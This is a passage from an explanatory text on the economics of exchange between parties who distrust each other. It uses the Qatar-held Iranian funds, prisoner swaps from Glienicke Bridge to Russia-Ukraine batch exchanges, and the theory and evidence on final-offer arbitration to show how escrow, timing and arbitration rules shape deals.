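According to Al Ansari, the 2023 transfer was meant to put the money under a particular financial mechanism, never to hand it directly to Iran. On that reading, the United States kept its promise when the money reached Qatar, and Iran had accepted the limits on its use, so this was not simply a broken escrow. But once the prisoners were home, Iran had nothing left to withhold, while the United States could still influence whether Iran could spend the money. Under the Algiers terms, by contrast, American influence over the escrowed assets ended when Algeria issued its certificate.

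The trade at a price of 70 shows why this kind of discretion is dangerous for the party that delivers. Suppose the buyer can tell the holder to freeze the 70 after the good arrives. The buyer has given up 70 for a good worth 100, and so is 30 ahead whether or not the holder pays the seller. The buyer gains nothing by honouring the deal, so they need only a small reason to block the payment, such as anger at the seller or the hope of getting something more. The United States had even less to lose by withholding the money in Qatar, because that money was Iran's to begin with.

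The frozen money also became leverage in later negotiations. In early June 2026, US officials worried that they would lose a key source of pressure if they unfroze Iranian funds, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran says $24b assets row stalls talks* (2026). The two countries reached an interim deal that month. On 29 June, Iran's president announced that Qatar would release the $6 billion, but US officials said no frozen assets had been released yet, according to Al Arabiya English's *Iran’s president says $6 billion of Iranian assets in Qatar to be* (2026).

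The next day Al Ansari explained that a transfer depended on the consent of the parties and the course of the talks, according to the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az (*Катар заявил об отсутствии прогресса по разморозке $6 млрд иранских активов*, 2026). This escrow pays only when both parties sign, so, predictably, money from one bargain became something to haggle over in the next. The talks did not go smoothly either, and by November Vice President JD Vance was working through Qatari and Pakistani mediators to secure a new ceasefire (Aydogan, *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal*, 2026).

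Discretion can help secure a deal. If the holder must pay as soon as the condition is met, a government cannot stop the payment when something alarming happens in the meantime, so it may refuse to sign. Without the restrictions, the 2023 exchange might not have happened. But the other side will value a payment that can be blocked at less than its face value, and may ask for more up front next time. The National (2026) reported that in May 2026 Iran's chief negotiator was pressing for $12 billion to be part of the initial memorandum with the United States. One would expect such a demand after the Qatar experience, although a government short of money might have made it anyway.

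### How much has to be at stake?

In a laboratory, a computer can hold the deposit and follow its rule every time, so researchers can study the deposit's size separately from the holder's honesty. Bracht and Feltovich (2007) did this in *Efficiency in the trust game* with 288 people, mostly undergraduates from London and Exeter.

Participants worked in pairs, one as the investor and the other as the allocator. The investor had 2 points and could keep or invest them. If the investor invested, the allocator received 8 points and could either split them 4–4 or keep them all. A selfish allocator would keep them all, so an investor who expects this doesn't invest. The investor then ends up with 2 points and the allocator with none, when a split would have given them 4 each. This is a one-sided version of the delivery problem, since only the investor can be cheated.

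In the escrow versions, the allocator first put some points into escrow, and the investor saw how many. An allocator who then kept the investment lost the deposit; otherwise the computer returned it. Forfeited points disappeared and did not compensate the investor. An allocator with a deposit of *a* gets 8 − *a* by keeping and 4 by splitting, so splitting earns more only if the deposit is above 4. Bracht and Feltovich allowed deposits of 0 or 3 in some sessions and 0, 3 or 6 in others. The allocator chose the deposit in half of the escrow sessions, and the computer imposed it in the other half.

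Everyone played five rounds without escrow and then ten rounds of one version, with changing partners. The table shows results from the last ten rounds. The final column is the share of the possible joint gain that pairs achieved, after subtracting forfeited deposits.

| Deposit | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escrow available | 40% | 41% | 40% |
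| 3, chosen (highest allowed) | 59% | 39% | 41% |
| 3, imposed (highest allowed) | 59% | 43% | 42% |
| 6, chosen | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| 6, imposed | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The deposit of 6 worked almost perfectly. Allocators who could choose it did so 76 percent of the time, with good reason, since investors rarely trusted those who deposited less.

The deposit of 3 attracted investors without making allocators more honest. In the sessions where 3 was the maximum, investors who invested after an allocator chose it got back 4 points about 39 percent of the time. That averages about 1.6 points, less than the 2 points they would have kept by not investing. Investors seem to have read the deposit as a sign of good intentions. When a deposit of 6 was also available, only 23 percent of them invested after an allocator chose 3, though allocators were about as likely to split as when 3 was the maximum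 (based on only eight investments). In the sessions with a maximum of 3, the rate at which allocators split fell from about half to zero over the ten rounds.

It made little difference whether the allocator chose the deposit or the computer imposed it. Bracht and Feltovich found only limited evidence that weak penalties drive out people's willingness to cooperate for its own sake, although earlier experiments had found that they can. A marketplace that required escrow for every sale would therefore probably not lose much goodwill, provided the deposits were large enough to remove the temptation to cheat. Small deposits could be worse than none if they made buyers or sellers careless.

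These results come from students playing for a few pounds, with a computer that always detected whether the allocator had split the money. They are good evidence about the size of a deposit, but they can't show how often real holders make mistakes or give in to pressure.

### Who gets the better price

The players in the experiment also had nothing to haggle over, because the only fair-dealing option was an even split. In most bargains the parties have to choose the terms, and escrow does not help them with that. The trade works just as well through escrow at a price of 45, where the buyer gains 55 and the seller 5, as at a price of 95, where the gains are reversed. The holder needs to know the price to collect the right amount, but has no reason to care whether it is fair.

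Escrow can even make the claiming problem more pressing. If neither party dares to hand over their side first, no trade happens, and a seller gains nothing by being the first to insist on a price of 95. Once escrow makes the trade safe, the parties have a gain of 60 to divide, and each has a reason to bind itself to a favourable price before the other does. They may also disagree about who chooses the escrow holder and who pays the fee.

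Iran's parliament set out four demands on 2 November 1980, including the return of the country's assets, and the parties took another eleven weeks to reach the terms that Algeria announced. The escrow did not determine the amount of money, since it could have held twice as much or half as much.

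## How do enemies exchange prisoners when neither will release first?

Enemies usually have to swap prisoners directly, and no court can make either side keep the agreement. A bank can hold money for months at little cost, but few governments want to hold somebody else's prisoners. Even under the Algiers Accords, only Iran's assets went into a neutral account, and the hostages flew straight out.

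A prisoner exchange is the delivery problem with people in place of the good and the money, because each side would do best by getting its own people back while keeping the other side's. Governments have two main ways around this. They can time the releases so closely that neither side can exploit the gap, or they can put only a few prisoners at risk at a time.

### A line across a bridge

On 10 February 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged prisoners on Glienicke Bridge, which joined West Berlin to East Germany. The Soviets returned Francis Gary Powers, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane they had shot down, and the Americans returned William Fisher, a KGB colonel better known as Rudolf Abel. The East German lawyer Wolfgang Vogel brokered the deal on Moscow's behalf, according to DW's *US-Russia prisoner swap triggers memories of Cold War Berlin* (2022). His American counterpart,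 James Donovan, later described the handover in his memoir *Strangers on a Bridge* (1964).

The two delegations walked out from opposite ends of the bridge and met in the middle, where a line marked the border. Guards brought each prisoner close to his side of the line, in view of the other delegation. Each side had also brought someone who knew the man it was getting back. The American sent to identify Powers asked him for the name of his high-school football coach. Powers couldn't remember it, but they confirmed his identity anyway.

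Everyone then waited, because the deal included a third man, an American student named Frederic Pryor. East Germany was to free him at Checkpoint Charlie, on the other side of the city. Once the Americans on the bridge heard that Pryor was out, Powers and Abel crossed the line at the same moment.

Each step prevented a way of cheating. Identifying the prisoners kept either side from sending a double. Because each delegation could see both prisoners, either could stop its own man if the other turned back. Until Abel reached the line, the Americans could pull him back, but afterwards they would have had to seize him in front of armed Soviet guards. Both men reached the line at the same time, so neither government ever held both of them.

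The eastern side released Pryor first, while the Americans still held Abel. It could risk this because it still held Powers, whom the Americans wanted more. A party can safely go first with a small part of the bargain if it holds back a part that the other side values highly.

The bridge worked without a neutral host because each side controlled its own end. John Kornblum, who coordinated later exchanges for the United States, told DW that the Americans insisted on handovers at places guarded by Soviet soldiers, not East German ones. He conceded that this might sound like Cold War rhetoric. It also had a practical advantage, because the armed guards answered to the government that had made the promise.

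### A host with a runway

On 1 August 2024, Russia and Belarus freed 16 people, who went to Germany and the United States, and Western countries sent eight Russians home, as Kramer recounts in *From Cold War-Era Spy Swaps to Kidnapping and Criminality*. The prisoners came from jails in seven countries, and the parties had no common border where they could meet on a bridge, so they flew everyone to Ankara.

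By Turkey's account, its intelligence agency took the prisoners off their planes, moved them to secure areas, supervised health checks, and authorized them to board their onward flights. The governments did not disclose most other details. The prisoner Moscow most wanted back was Vadim Krasikov, a Russian assassin serving a life sentence in Germany. If the Russians had taken him aboard and then refused to hand over an American, Turkey could have kept their plane on the ground, a power that nobody had on the bridge.

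For a few hours, Turkey acted as an escrow holder for people instead of money. The exchange became irreversible at take-off, and no plane could leave without Turkish permission. Both sides therefore depended on Turkey, which could have held up the planes for reasons of its own. Doing so would have risked its relations with both sides, since Turkey is a NATO member that had kept working relations with Moscow.

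The host did not decide which prisoners would be exchanged. Germany had to free a convicted murderer, and Wilson Center's *Prisoner Exchange with Russia Puts Germany Center Stage (Again)* argues that Germany could agree only because the deal also freed German citizens and Russian dissidents. A larger deal gave more governments a reason to take part, but it also let more of them block it. On 21 July, eleven days before the exchange, President Biden was still calling Slovenia's leader to arrange the release of two Russian spies.

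### When one side goes first in Gaza

The ceasefire between Israel and Hamas in early 2025 used a riskier order, with Hamas handing over hostages before Israel released Palestinian prisoners. On 22 February Hamas freed six hostages, but Israel delayed the release of the 620 prisoners it was due to free just after, as CBS News reported in *Israel delays release of hundreds of Palestinian prisoners after 6 hostages freed*.

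Israel said it would delay releasing prisoners until Hamas had assured the release of the next hostages, "and without the humiliating ceremonies". Masked gunmen had paraded hostages before crowds, and a Hamas video showed two captives watching others go free. Hamas replied that Israel was violating the agreement, and its spokesman accused Prime Minister Netanyahu of stalling. The two sides already had reason to distrust each other's deliveries. Two days earlier, Hamas had handed over a body it identified as Shiri Bibas, an Israeli mother, but forensic tests showed it was someone else. Hamas suggested this was a mistake and delivered the right body the next day.

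Whichever side's explanation one accepts, the order of release let Israel hold back the 620 prisoners after it had received the six hostages. Those six were the last living hostages due in the ceasefire's first phase, so Hamas had less left to withhold than in earlier weeks, though it still had the bodies of four hostages that it was due to return.

Egyptian mediators ended the impasse by arranging a simultaneous exchange. On the night of 26–27 February, Hamas gave the four bodies to the Red Cross without a ceremony while Israel began releasing the prisoners. This removed both the requirement that Hamas deliver first and the public display that Israel objected to. The mediators' choice suggests that simultaneous release might have prevented the dispute, though one episode can't prove it.

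### Exchange in batches

Hundreds of prisoners can't all cross a line at once. Russia and Ukraine have dealt with this partly by dividing large exchanges into batches. In May 2025 they exchanged 1,000 prisoners each over three days, in batches of 390, 307 and 303. In March 2026 they exchanged 200 each on one day and 300 each on the next.

To see why batches help, suppose each government values getting one of its own soldiers back at 2 and keeping one enemy soldier at 1. A swap of 1,000 for 1,000 then gains each side 1,000. If one side releases everyone first and the other releases nobody, the first side loses 1,000.

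Now suppose they split the swap into n equal steps. In each step, one side releases a batch, the other releases a batch of the same size, and either side stops as soon as the other cheats. The side that goes first is never more than one batch ahead, so the most it can lose is 1,000/n, or 100 with ten steps. If the cheating comes later, gains from earlier steps offset some or all of that loss. In this example, one honest step gains 100, which is enough to offset all of it.

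Real batches are rarely equal. The largest in May 2025 was 39 percent of the total rather than a third, and the largest in March 2026 was 60 percent rather than half. Smaller batches would have cut the risk further, but every extra handover needs transport, guards and a safe route. (Programs can split an exchange much more finely, for instance by releasing digital secrets bit by bit.)

### The last batch

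Like the instalments in Schelling's Red Cross example, a step-by-step exchange is weakest at the end. Suppose Ukraine releases first in each step and Russia second. After Ukraine releases its tenth and last batch, Russia has all its soldiers back and still holds 100 Ukrainians. If Russia cares only about this exchange, it keeps them. Ukraine can foresee this, so it doesn't release its last batch. But then Russia has nothing to gain by releasing its ninth batch, and Ukraine can foresee that too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier step, so the exchange never starts.

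The argument holds only if cheating is worthwhile at the last step, and small enough batches can prevent that. Suppose that breaking a deal harms a government as much as giving up 50 prisoners would, because it angers the mediator or the families of prisoners still waiting. The government would then gain by keeping a last batch of 100, but not by keeping one of 40. With 25 steps of 40, cheating at the last step isn't worthwhile, so the unravelling never begins.

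The parties have another reason to release the last batch if they expect another exchange next month. Suppose every exchange is the same size, and cheating once ends them all. By cheating, a government keeps 1 for each enemy soldier it fails to release, but gives up a gain of 1 for each soldier in every later exchange. If the chance of another exchange after each one is 50 percent, it can expect one more on average, so cheating and honesty are worth the same. At any higher chance, honesty is better. More generally, for honesty to be at least as good as cheating, the chance of another exchange has to be at least the value of keeping an enemy soldier divided by the value of recovering one of its own.

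Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners repeatedly. Their swap of 160 prisoners each on 26 June 2026 was the 76th since 2022, according to IANS's *Russia and Ukraine Swap 160 Prisoners Each in Latest Exchange* (2026). On 23 October they exchanged 270 each at a border crossing in Belarus, their second exchange in two days, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Exchange 540 POWs* (2026). Belarus is Russia's ally, so Ukraine was evidently not relying on a neutral host. Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia, Ukraine exchange 160 captured soldiers each* (2026) describes exchanges of prisoners and human remains as one of the few areas where the two governments cooperate.

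This record fits the theory, but we can't tell from it how much repetition contributed. The United Arab Emirates mediated many of the swaps, and both governments face pressure from soldiers' families, which may also have helped. The theory also predicts trouble when the parties expect no more exchanges. In a final swap of all remaining prisoners at the end of the war, neither side would risk losing future exchanges by cheating.

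### The exchange agreed in Abu Dhabi

Safe handovers don't help until the parties agree on whom to hand over. At talks in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November 2026, Russia and Ukraine agreed in principle to a major exchange and left the numbers for the next day (Rouhana, 2026, *Russia, Ukraine reach deal on prisoner swap*). Two weeks later Kyrylo Budanov, head of the Ukrainian president's office, said that the exchange would happen gradually and that the first prisoners might return in late November or early December (Шподарева, 2026, *Буданов розкрив деталі підготовки масштабного обміну полоненими*).

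On 2 December the Kremlin aide Vladimir Medinsky said that Russia was ready to exchange 1,175 prisoners for 1,175. He said that Russia had sent Ukraine a list of 1,175 Ukrainian prisoners a week earlier, that Kyiv had picked only 117 of them, and that Moscow had received no list of Russians in return (Коммерсантъ, *Мединский*, 2026). Ukraine's Coordination Headquarters, which handles prisoners of war, called his statement an information provocation meant to discredit Ukraine with its partners and sow discord at home (24 Канал, *Россияне вновь заявили, что Киев "не хочет забирать пленных*, 2026). It also said it had sent its lists in advance (h.ua, *Росія заявила про готовність обміняти 1175 українських військовополонених*, 2026).

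NV's *Ukraine and Russia could exchange more than 1,000 prisoners by week’s end* (2026) reports that the exchange had still not taken place on 7 December, and that Budanov hoped it would happen by the end of that week. He gave priority to women, the wounded, the seriously ill and those in captivity longest.

An equal number on each side is an obvious rate of exchange, and it spares Russia and Ukraine an argument about how many of one side's prisoners to trade for one of the other's. It leaves open who chooses the prisoners. Medinsky complained of "selection", but a government that wants its wounded home first has good reason to select. Cold War negotiators faced the same difficulty and also had to agree on a ratio. In 1985 they traded four eastern agents for 25 people held in the East, and the historian Norbert Pötzl told DW that each such ratio took long negotiations because spies differed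 in value.

### Hostages as security

Governments once handed over hostages to make their promises believable. After the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1748, Britain sent two noblemen to stay in France until France got Cape Breton Island back. France held them only to give Britain a reason to return the island.

In a prisoner exchange, each side wants the people themselves, and a completed deal leaves nobody in custody. A hostage given as security, by contrast, stays in custody until the promise is kept and then goes home. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), saw the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of the old practice of giving hostages, with each side's whole population in the other's power.

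The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier must spend 30 on equipment useful for only one customer, and then 40 to make the product, and the two agree on a price of 70. If the customer can cancel freely, it will do so whenever the product turns out to be worth less than 70 to it. But once the supplier has bought the equipment, making the product costs only 40 more, so cancelling when it is worth 60 wastes 20. If the customer posts a bond of 30 and forfeits it by cancelling, it will cancel only when the product is worth less than the 40 it costs to make.

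A good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it and worth little to the side that holds it. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and would do better to offer the plainer one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. Money is a riskier hostage because the holder can use it. Bracht and Feltovich's experiment avoided this problem because nobody received the forfeited deposits.

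When Israel withheld the 620 prisoners until Hamas had assured the next release, it turned people it owed under one part of the deal into security for another part. This is a risk in any exchange where one side receives first, because that side can attach new conditions to what it still owes.

### Do exchanges encourage hostage-taking?

A reliable way to trade prisoners also gives governments a reason to take them. In August 1986 American agents arrested Gennadii Zakharov, a Soviet spy at the United Nations. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, because its chief wanted someone to trade for Zakharov. The two governments exchanged them a month after that. Kramer argues that Russia has since made this a regular practice, and that exchanges such as the 2022 trade of the basketball player Brittney Griner for the arms dealer Viktor Bout create moral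 hazard, because Russia has a strong incentive to seize more people if doing so brings rewards and no punishment.

Some statistical evidence supports the worry, though it concerns terrorists rather than states. Brandt, George and Sandler estimated in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016) that successful negotiations by kidnappers led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries.

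A government could try to remove the incentive by committing never to trade. If kidnappers believed it, they would have less reason to take anyone. But once they have taken someone, the government comes under pressure to trade, because the family is on television and a deal would bring a citizen home. Kidnappers who expect it to give way won't be deterred. Kramer himself doesn't think Western leaders should have refused the 2024 exchange. He wants them to find ways to punish Russia for the arrests.

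The objection is much weaker against exchanges of soldiers captured in battle. Russia and Ukraine would take prisoners even if no swap were possible, and the prospect of one gives each army an extra reason to capture enemy soldiers alive and keep them alive. A good handover works the same way in both cases, so a procedure that safely returns prisoners of war can also serve a government that arrests journalists in order to trade them.

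## Does final-offer arbitration make demands more reasonable?

Most bargains lack terms as obvious as an equal exchange of prisoners. Sealed offers can set the terms if they happen to be compatible, but if Ann and Ben each demand $8 of a $10 total, somebody still has to divide the money. They could leave that to an arbitrator, a neutral party whose decision binds them both. A conventional arbitrator may impose any award, whereas in final-offer arbitration each side submits one last offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged.

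Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes by final-offer arbitration since 1974, and at least 14 American states have used it for public employees' wages. Some tax treaties, such as the one between the United States and Canada, use it when both governments want to tax the same profits. Australia made it the default in its 2021 law on what platforms such as Google and Facebook pay news publishers. Rod Sims, who headed the country's competition regulator, told Parliament that the method's main advantage was that "it stops ambit claims", meaning opening demands deliberately set far too high (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2025, *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*).

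### The trouble with splitting the difference

The case for final-offer arbitration goes back to Carl Stevens's *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (1966). Suppose an employer offers a 2 percent raise, the union asks for 6, and the arbitrator splits the difference and awards 4. If the union had asked for 10, the award would have been 6. Each point the union adds to its demand raises the award by half a point, and so does each point the employer concedes. Neither side has a reason to make concessions before the arbitrator steps in. Economists call this the chilling effect.

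Compulsory arbitration may have encouraged unions and employers in Germany to take extreme positions in the late 1920s. According to *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos 2005), the historian Knut Borchardt argued that unions made excessive demands, employers offered nothing, and arbitrators awarded half of what the unions wanted. Borchardt also blamed the resulting wages for deepening the depression, which set off a long controversy.

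Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found that arbitrators tended to split the difference between the two offers and showed almost no sign of consulting the facts of the case. Other surveys of arbitrators, reviewed by Kong and colleagues, found that they gave the offers more weight when the offers were close together. If so, a party making an absurd demand would gain less than half a point for each extra point it demanded.

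Stevens wanted to take away the arbitrator's power to compromise. If the arbitrator thinks 4 percent is fair, an employer offering 3 beats a union asking for 6, and the union would have done better to ask for 4.5. Supporters also expected the parties to settle for fear of losing outright. Farber and Katz (1977), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, quote the argument that such uncertainty would compel them "to seek security in agreement". So the procedure should produce more moderate offers and more settlements, but it could achieve one without the other.

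### Why the offers don't meet in the middle

In the early 1980s, Henry Farber and then Brams and Merrill, in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983), worked out what offers the parties should make. Suppose a baseball player and his club cannot agree on a salary, and the arbitrators choose whichever offer is closer to the figure they consider fair. Neither side knows that figure, but both have the same beliefs about it, and both care only about the average result.

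Call the club's offer a, the player's demand b, and the midpoint between them m. The club wins if the arbitrators' figure is below m. If F(m) is the probability of that, the average salary is

a × F(m) + b × (1 − F(m)).

If the player raises his demand by a dollar, he gets an extra dollar whenever he wins, which is worth 1 − F(m) on average. But the midpoint rises by 50 cents, so he loses some hearings that he would have won, and each of those costs him the whole gap, b − a. The chance that the arbitrators' figure falls in that 50-cent strip is f(m)/2, where f is the probability density. The player has no reason to change his demand when the gain and the loss balance:

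1 − F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2.

The club faces the same trade-off in reverse:

F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2.

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(m) and 1 − F(m) must both be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the arbitrators' likely figures, and each side wins half the time. Putting one half into either equation gives the gap:

b − a = 1/f(m).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gap between the two offers is about 2.5σ. If the median is $10 million and the standard deviation is $2 million, the gap is about $5 million, with the club offering $7.5 million and the player asking for $12.5 million. If the club's offer stayed the same, a demand of either $11.5 million or $13.5 million would lower the player's average award from $10 million to about $9.9 million.

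The club and the player don't both name $10 million because, if the club did, the player could do better by asking for $11 million. He would have a 40 percent chance of getting the extra million and would still get $10 million if he lost. The more moderate one side's offer is, the less the other side risks by being greedy. Brams and Merrill found that for most common distributions the offers end up at least two standard deviations apart, and concluded that the procedure may fail at its declared purpose of making them converge.

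Under the formula, halving the standard deviation also halves the gap between the offers, and the gap disappears if both sides can predict the arbitrator's figure exactly. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015) reports David Dickinson's result that the offers move further apart if each side optimistically thinks the arbitrator leans towards it.

Brams and Merrill later proposed a rule meant to close the gap, in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*. If the arbitrators' own figure falls between the two offers, they choose the nearer offer. If it falls outside them, that figure becomes the award. A player who asks for $10.5 million can still get $13 million if the arbitrators think he is worth that much. Since a moderate offer no longer rules out a better award, each side can move toward the other to win the cases where the arbitrators' figure falls between the offers,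 and in theory the offers meet at the median. But in a laboratory test that Dickinson ran in 2004, the rule produced more disputes than either of the ordinary kinds of arbitration, according to Kritikos.

All of this concerns disputes over one number. When several issues are open, the arbitrator may choose between whole packages or decide issue by issue. In the second case, the arbitrator can pick the union's offer on wages and the employer's offer on working hours, which restores some of the compromise that Stevens wanted to forbid.

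### Naming a figure first no longer pays

When Ann visibly bound herself to $8, Ben's best reply was to take $2, because refusing would have left him with nothing. Under final-offer arbitration, the same tactic backfires. If the player publicly and irrevocably demands $16 million before the club has filed, the club can refuse and go to a hearing. Its best reply is to offer about $6.7 million, which the arbitrators will choose about three times in four. The player then gets about $9 million on average, down from $10 million.

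The player would neither gain nor lose by announcing his equilibrium demand of $12.5 million. The club's best reply would still be $7.5 million, and the average would still be $10 million. Every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, and in such games a party can reveal its equilibrium offer without being worse off.

So the rule for choosing between the offers removes the advantage of going first, even without secrecy. In New Jersey, where police and fire unions used final-offer arbitration for years, the parties could revise their offers during the proceedings, and practitioners told Kong and colleagues that each side knew what the other would submit. This makes final-offer arbitration more robust than sealed offers, which no longer work as a simultaneous procedure if one side sees the other's offer before submitting its own.

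The argument depends on the arbitrators forming their view of the case independently of the offers. If an early, confident demand of $16 million persuaded them that the player was worth more than $10 million, going first could again be an advantage.

### Do more parties settle?

Stevens also hoped that parties would avoid the hearing. Final-offer arbitration does make the hearing riskier in theory. In the example above, a conventional award has a standard deviation of $2 million if the arbitrators impose their own figure. The final-offer award is always either $7.5 million or $12.5 million, so its standard deviation is $2.5 million.

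Whether extra risk helps depends on how the parties feel about it and what award they expect. Suppose that the player and the club would each give up $200,000 to avoid the uncertainty, and that both expect an average award of $10 million. The player will accept anything above $9.8 million and the club will pay up to $10.2 million, so they can settle anywhere in between. If both expect the arbitrators to favour them, that range can disappear, as it did for the plaintiff and defendant who disagreed about the likely outcome of a trial.

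In Farber and Katz's general formula, more uncertainty widens the range of possible deals if the parties, taken together, dislike risk, and narrows it if they like risk. A public employer might like risk, for instance, if it can take the credit for a low award and blame the arbitrator for a high one. Uncertainty also makes it easier for each side to be too optimistic about its chances. In *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of the experiments, Dickinson (2014) concluded that optimism does more to prevent settlements than attitudes to risk do.

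Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues tested the claim in a laboratory in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990, published in 1992). Pairs of subjects bargained over a sum of money, and a computer arbitrated if they failed to agree. It drew its "fair" award from the same distribution under conventional and final-offer arbitration, so only the rules differed. Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration. In the closest comparison they were 10 percentage points more common, and three later experiments found differences of 5 to 12 points in the same direction. Both kinds of arbitration led to more disputes than having no arbitration, where a pair that failed to agree got nothing.

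Kritikos got a different result with people as arbitrators. Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to split about 13 euros, and the sum shrank if they took too long. Without arbitration, about 10 percent of negotiations failed and fewer than half ended in an equal split. Under conventional arbitration, a third of negotiations ended in a dispute. Under final-offer arbitration, disputes were only slightly more common than without arbitration, and 80 percent of pairs split the money equally.

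Kritikos argues that a computer drawing random numbers cannot produce a chilling effect, because bargainers cannot influence it. Ashenfelter and colleagues told their subjects this. Their experiment therefore leaves out the fault in conventional arbitration that Stevens most wanted to fix, and isolates the effect of the added uncertainty, which did not lead to more settlements. With human arbitrators, people can hope to gain by holding out under the conventional procedure, and final-offer rules remove that hope. Kritikos's subjects could also easily guess that a human arbitrator would think half was fair. The gap formula predicts close offers in such a case, so his result may not apply to a dispute in which nobody knows what is fair.

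The timing of final offers also matters. Final-offer arbitration has been spreading, including to disputes over American medical bills since 2022, which would be strange if it reliably caused more disputes. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, suspected that earlier experiments had tested the wrong version, because in most of them bargaining ended before the parties submitted their final offers. Under the default rules of the American Arbitration Association, the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing and can keep negotiating.

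In one experiment, subjects bargained over a claim whose strength only the claimant knew. When bargaining ended before the exchange of final offers, the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was 15 percentage points higher than under conventional arbitration. When bargaining came after the exchange, it was 4 points lower, too small a difference to clearly favor either procedure.

Their model offers one possible reason why the earlier version does badly. A defendant whose settlement offer has been refused infers that the claim is probably strong, much as he would after a failed settlement escrow, and submits a more generous final offer to avoid losing. A claimant with a weak case can exploit this by refusing too. With the experiment's payoffs, she would settle for $1.00 under conventional arbitration but hold out for $1.80 if a refusal convinced the defendant that her case was strong.

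### New Jersey changes its rules

The best evidence from real disputes comes from New Jersey, where police officers and firefighters may not strike. When wage talks failed, state law required final-offer arbitration until 1996 and conventional arbitration afterwards. The state picked seven arbitrators at random from a panel of about 60, and each party struck out up to three and ranked the rest. This made it hard for an arbitrator with a reputation for bias to get work.

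Kong and colleagues studied 586 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995. The unions' demands averaged 1.7 percentage points more than the employers' offers, so the two sides did not converge. To compare the procedures, Kong and colleagues built a statistical model of these cases and used it to simulate how the conventional cases of 1996 to 2000 would have gone under final-offer rules. The table gives their results in percentage points of wage increase. The gaps in the first row come from their 2021 draft, in which they analysed 117 conventional cases.

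| | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the offers | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of the award | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average squared distance from the ideal raise | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The "ideal raise" is the one that would best serve the public interest, which New Jersey law tells arbitrators to consider. Nobody can observe it, so the last row is an estimate that depends on the model. By that estimate, a typical award missed the ideal by about a quarter of a percentage point under conventional arbitration and by nearly half a point under final-offer arbitration (the square roots of the figures in the row).

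Final-offer arbitration thus produced more reasonable offers but worse awards, because the arbitrator has to choose one of the two offers. An arbitrator who is confident that 3.7 percent is right cannot award it if the offers are 3.2 and 4.1. The awards were worse even though arbitrators could learn more from the offers. An exaggerated offer is likely to lose under final-offer rules, so the offers carry information about what the parties know, as Robert Gibbons had shown in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (1988). Kong and colleagues estimate that conventional offers conveyed only about a third as much information, measured by its precision.

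The comparison assumes that conventional arbitrators award their honest best estimate. It may flatter conventional arbitration, because Bloom found that arbitrators split the difference. The data give some support to Kong and colleagues' assumption. If the arbitrators had simply split the difference, the offers alone would have predicted the awards almost perfectly, but the offers and the known facts of each case together accounted for only half of the variation. The result may still apply only to New Jersey. In other simulations, final-offer arbitration did better in some cases of moderate uncertainty, where the arbitrator had a lot to learn from the offers but the offers were not too far apart.

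The rule change also had little effect on how often the parties settled. The number of arbitration awards stayed about the same after 1996. Kong and colleagues estimate that switching procedures changed the value of a hearing to the union by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to push either side to settle.

These findings are compatible with the experiments and the theory. Offers can be much closer together under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration and still be far apart. Whether the parties settle depends on what they expect from a hearing, and that may hardly change even when the offers they would submit there change a lot. Even when both offers are moderate, neither may be the award that the arbitrator would have preferred.

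### Winning more by asking for less

New Jersey changed its rules partly because people thought the old ones favoured the unions, which had won 63 percent of the final-offer cases. But a high win rate is weak evidence of bias, because each side chooses its own offer and can win more often by asking for less.

Kong and colleagues estimate that the unions disliked risk more than the employers did. A risk-averse union makes a more moderate demand, wins more than half of its cases, and gets a slightly higher average raise than a risk-neutral union would. It still considers itself worse off, because it would accept a guaranteed raise considerably below that average to avoid the gamble. An employer that knows this can offer less in the negotiations before arbitration.

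Choosing a final offer also takes skill. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* covers the 18 years of New Jersey's final-offer system and finds that parties constructed and presented their offers more successfully with an expert, such as a lawyer, than on their own. By the last three years, both sides used an expert in 84 percent of cases. Parties may need practice or paid help before they behave as the theory assumes.

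### Baseball in 2026

Baseball players with a few years' service are not yet free to sign with the highest bidder, but they can take their club to arbitration. Each January, players and clubs that haven't agreed on a one-year salary exchange proposed figures. If they still don't settle, a panel of three arbitrators picks one of the two figures. On deadline day in 2026, about 150 players agreed to deals and 18 exchanged figures instead, according to MLB.com's *3 takeaways from arbitration deadline* (2026).

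Most of the 18 players asked for close to what their clubs offered, with a median gap of $500,000. The exception was Tarik Skubal, who had won the award for the American League's best pitcher two years in a row. He asked for $32 million and the Detroit Tigers offered $19 million, the largest gap in the system's history. The arbitrators only had to decide whether he was worth more or less than the midpoint, $25.5 million.

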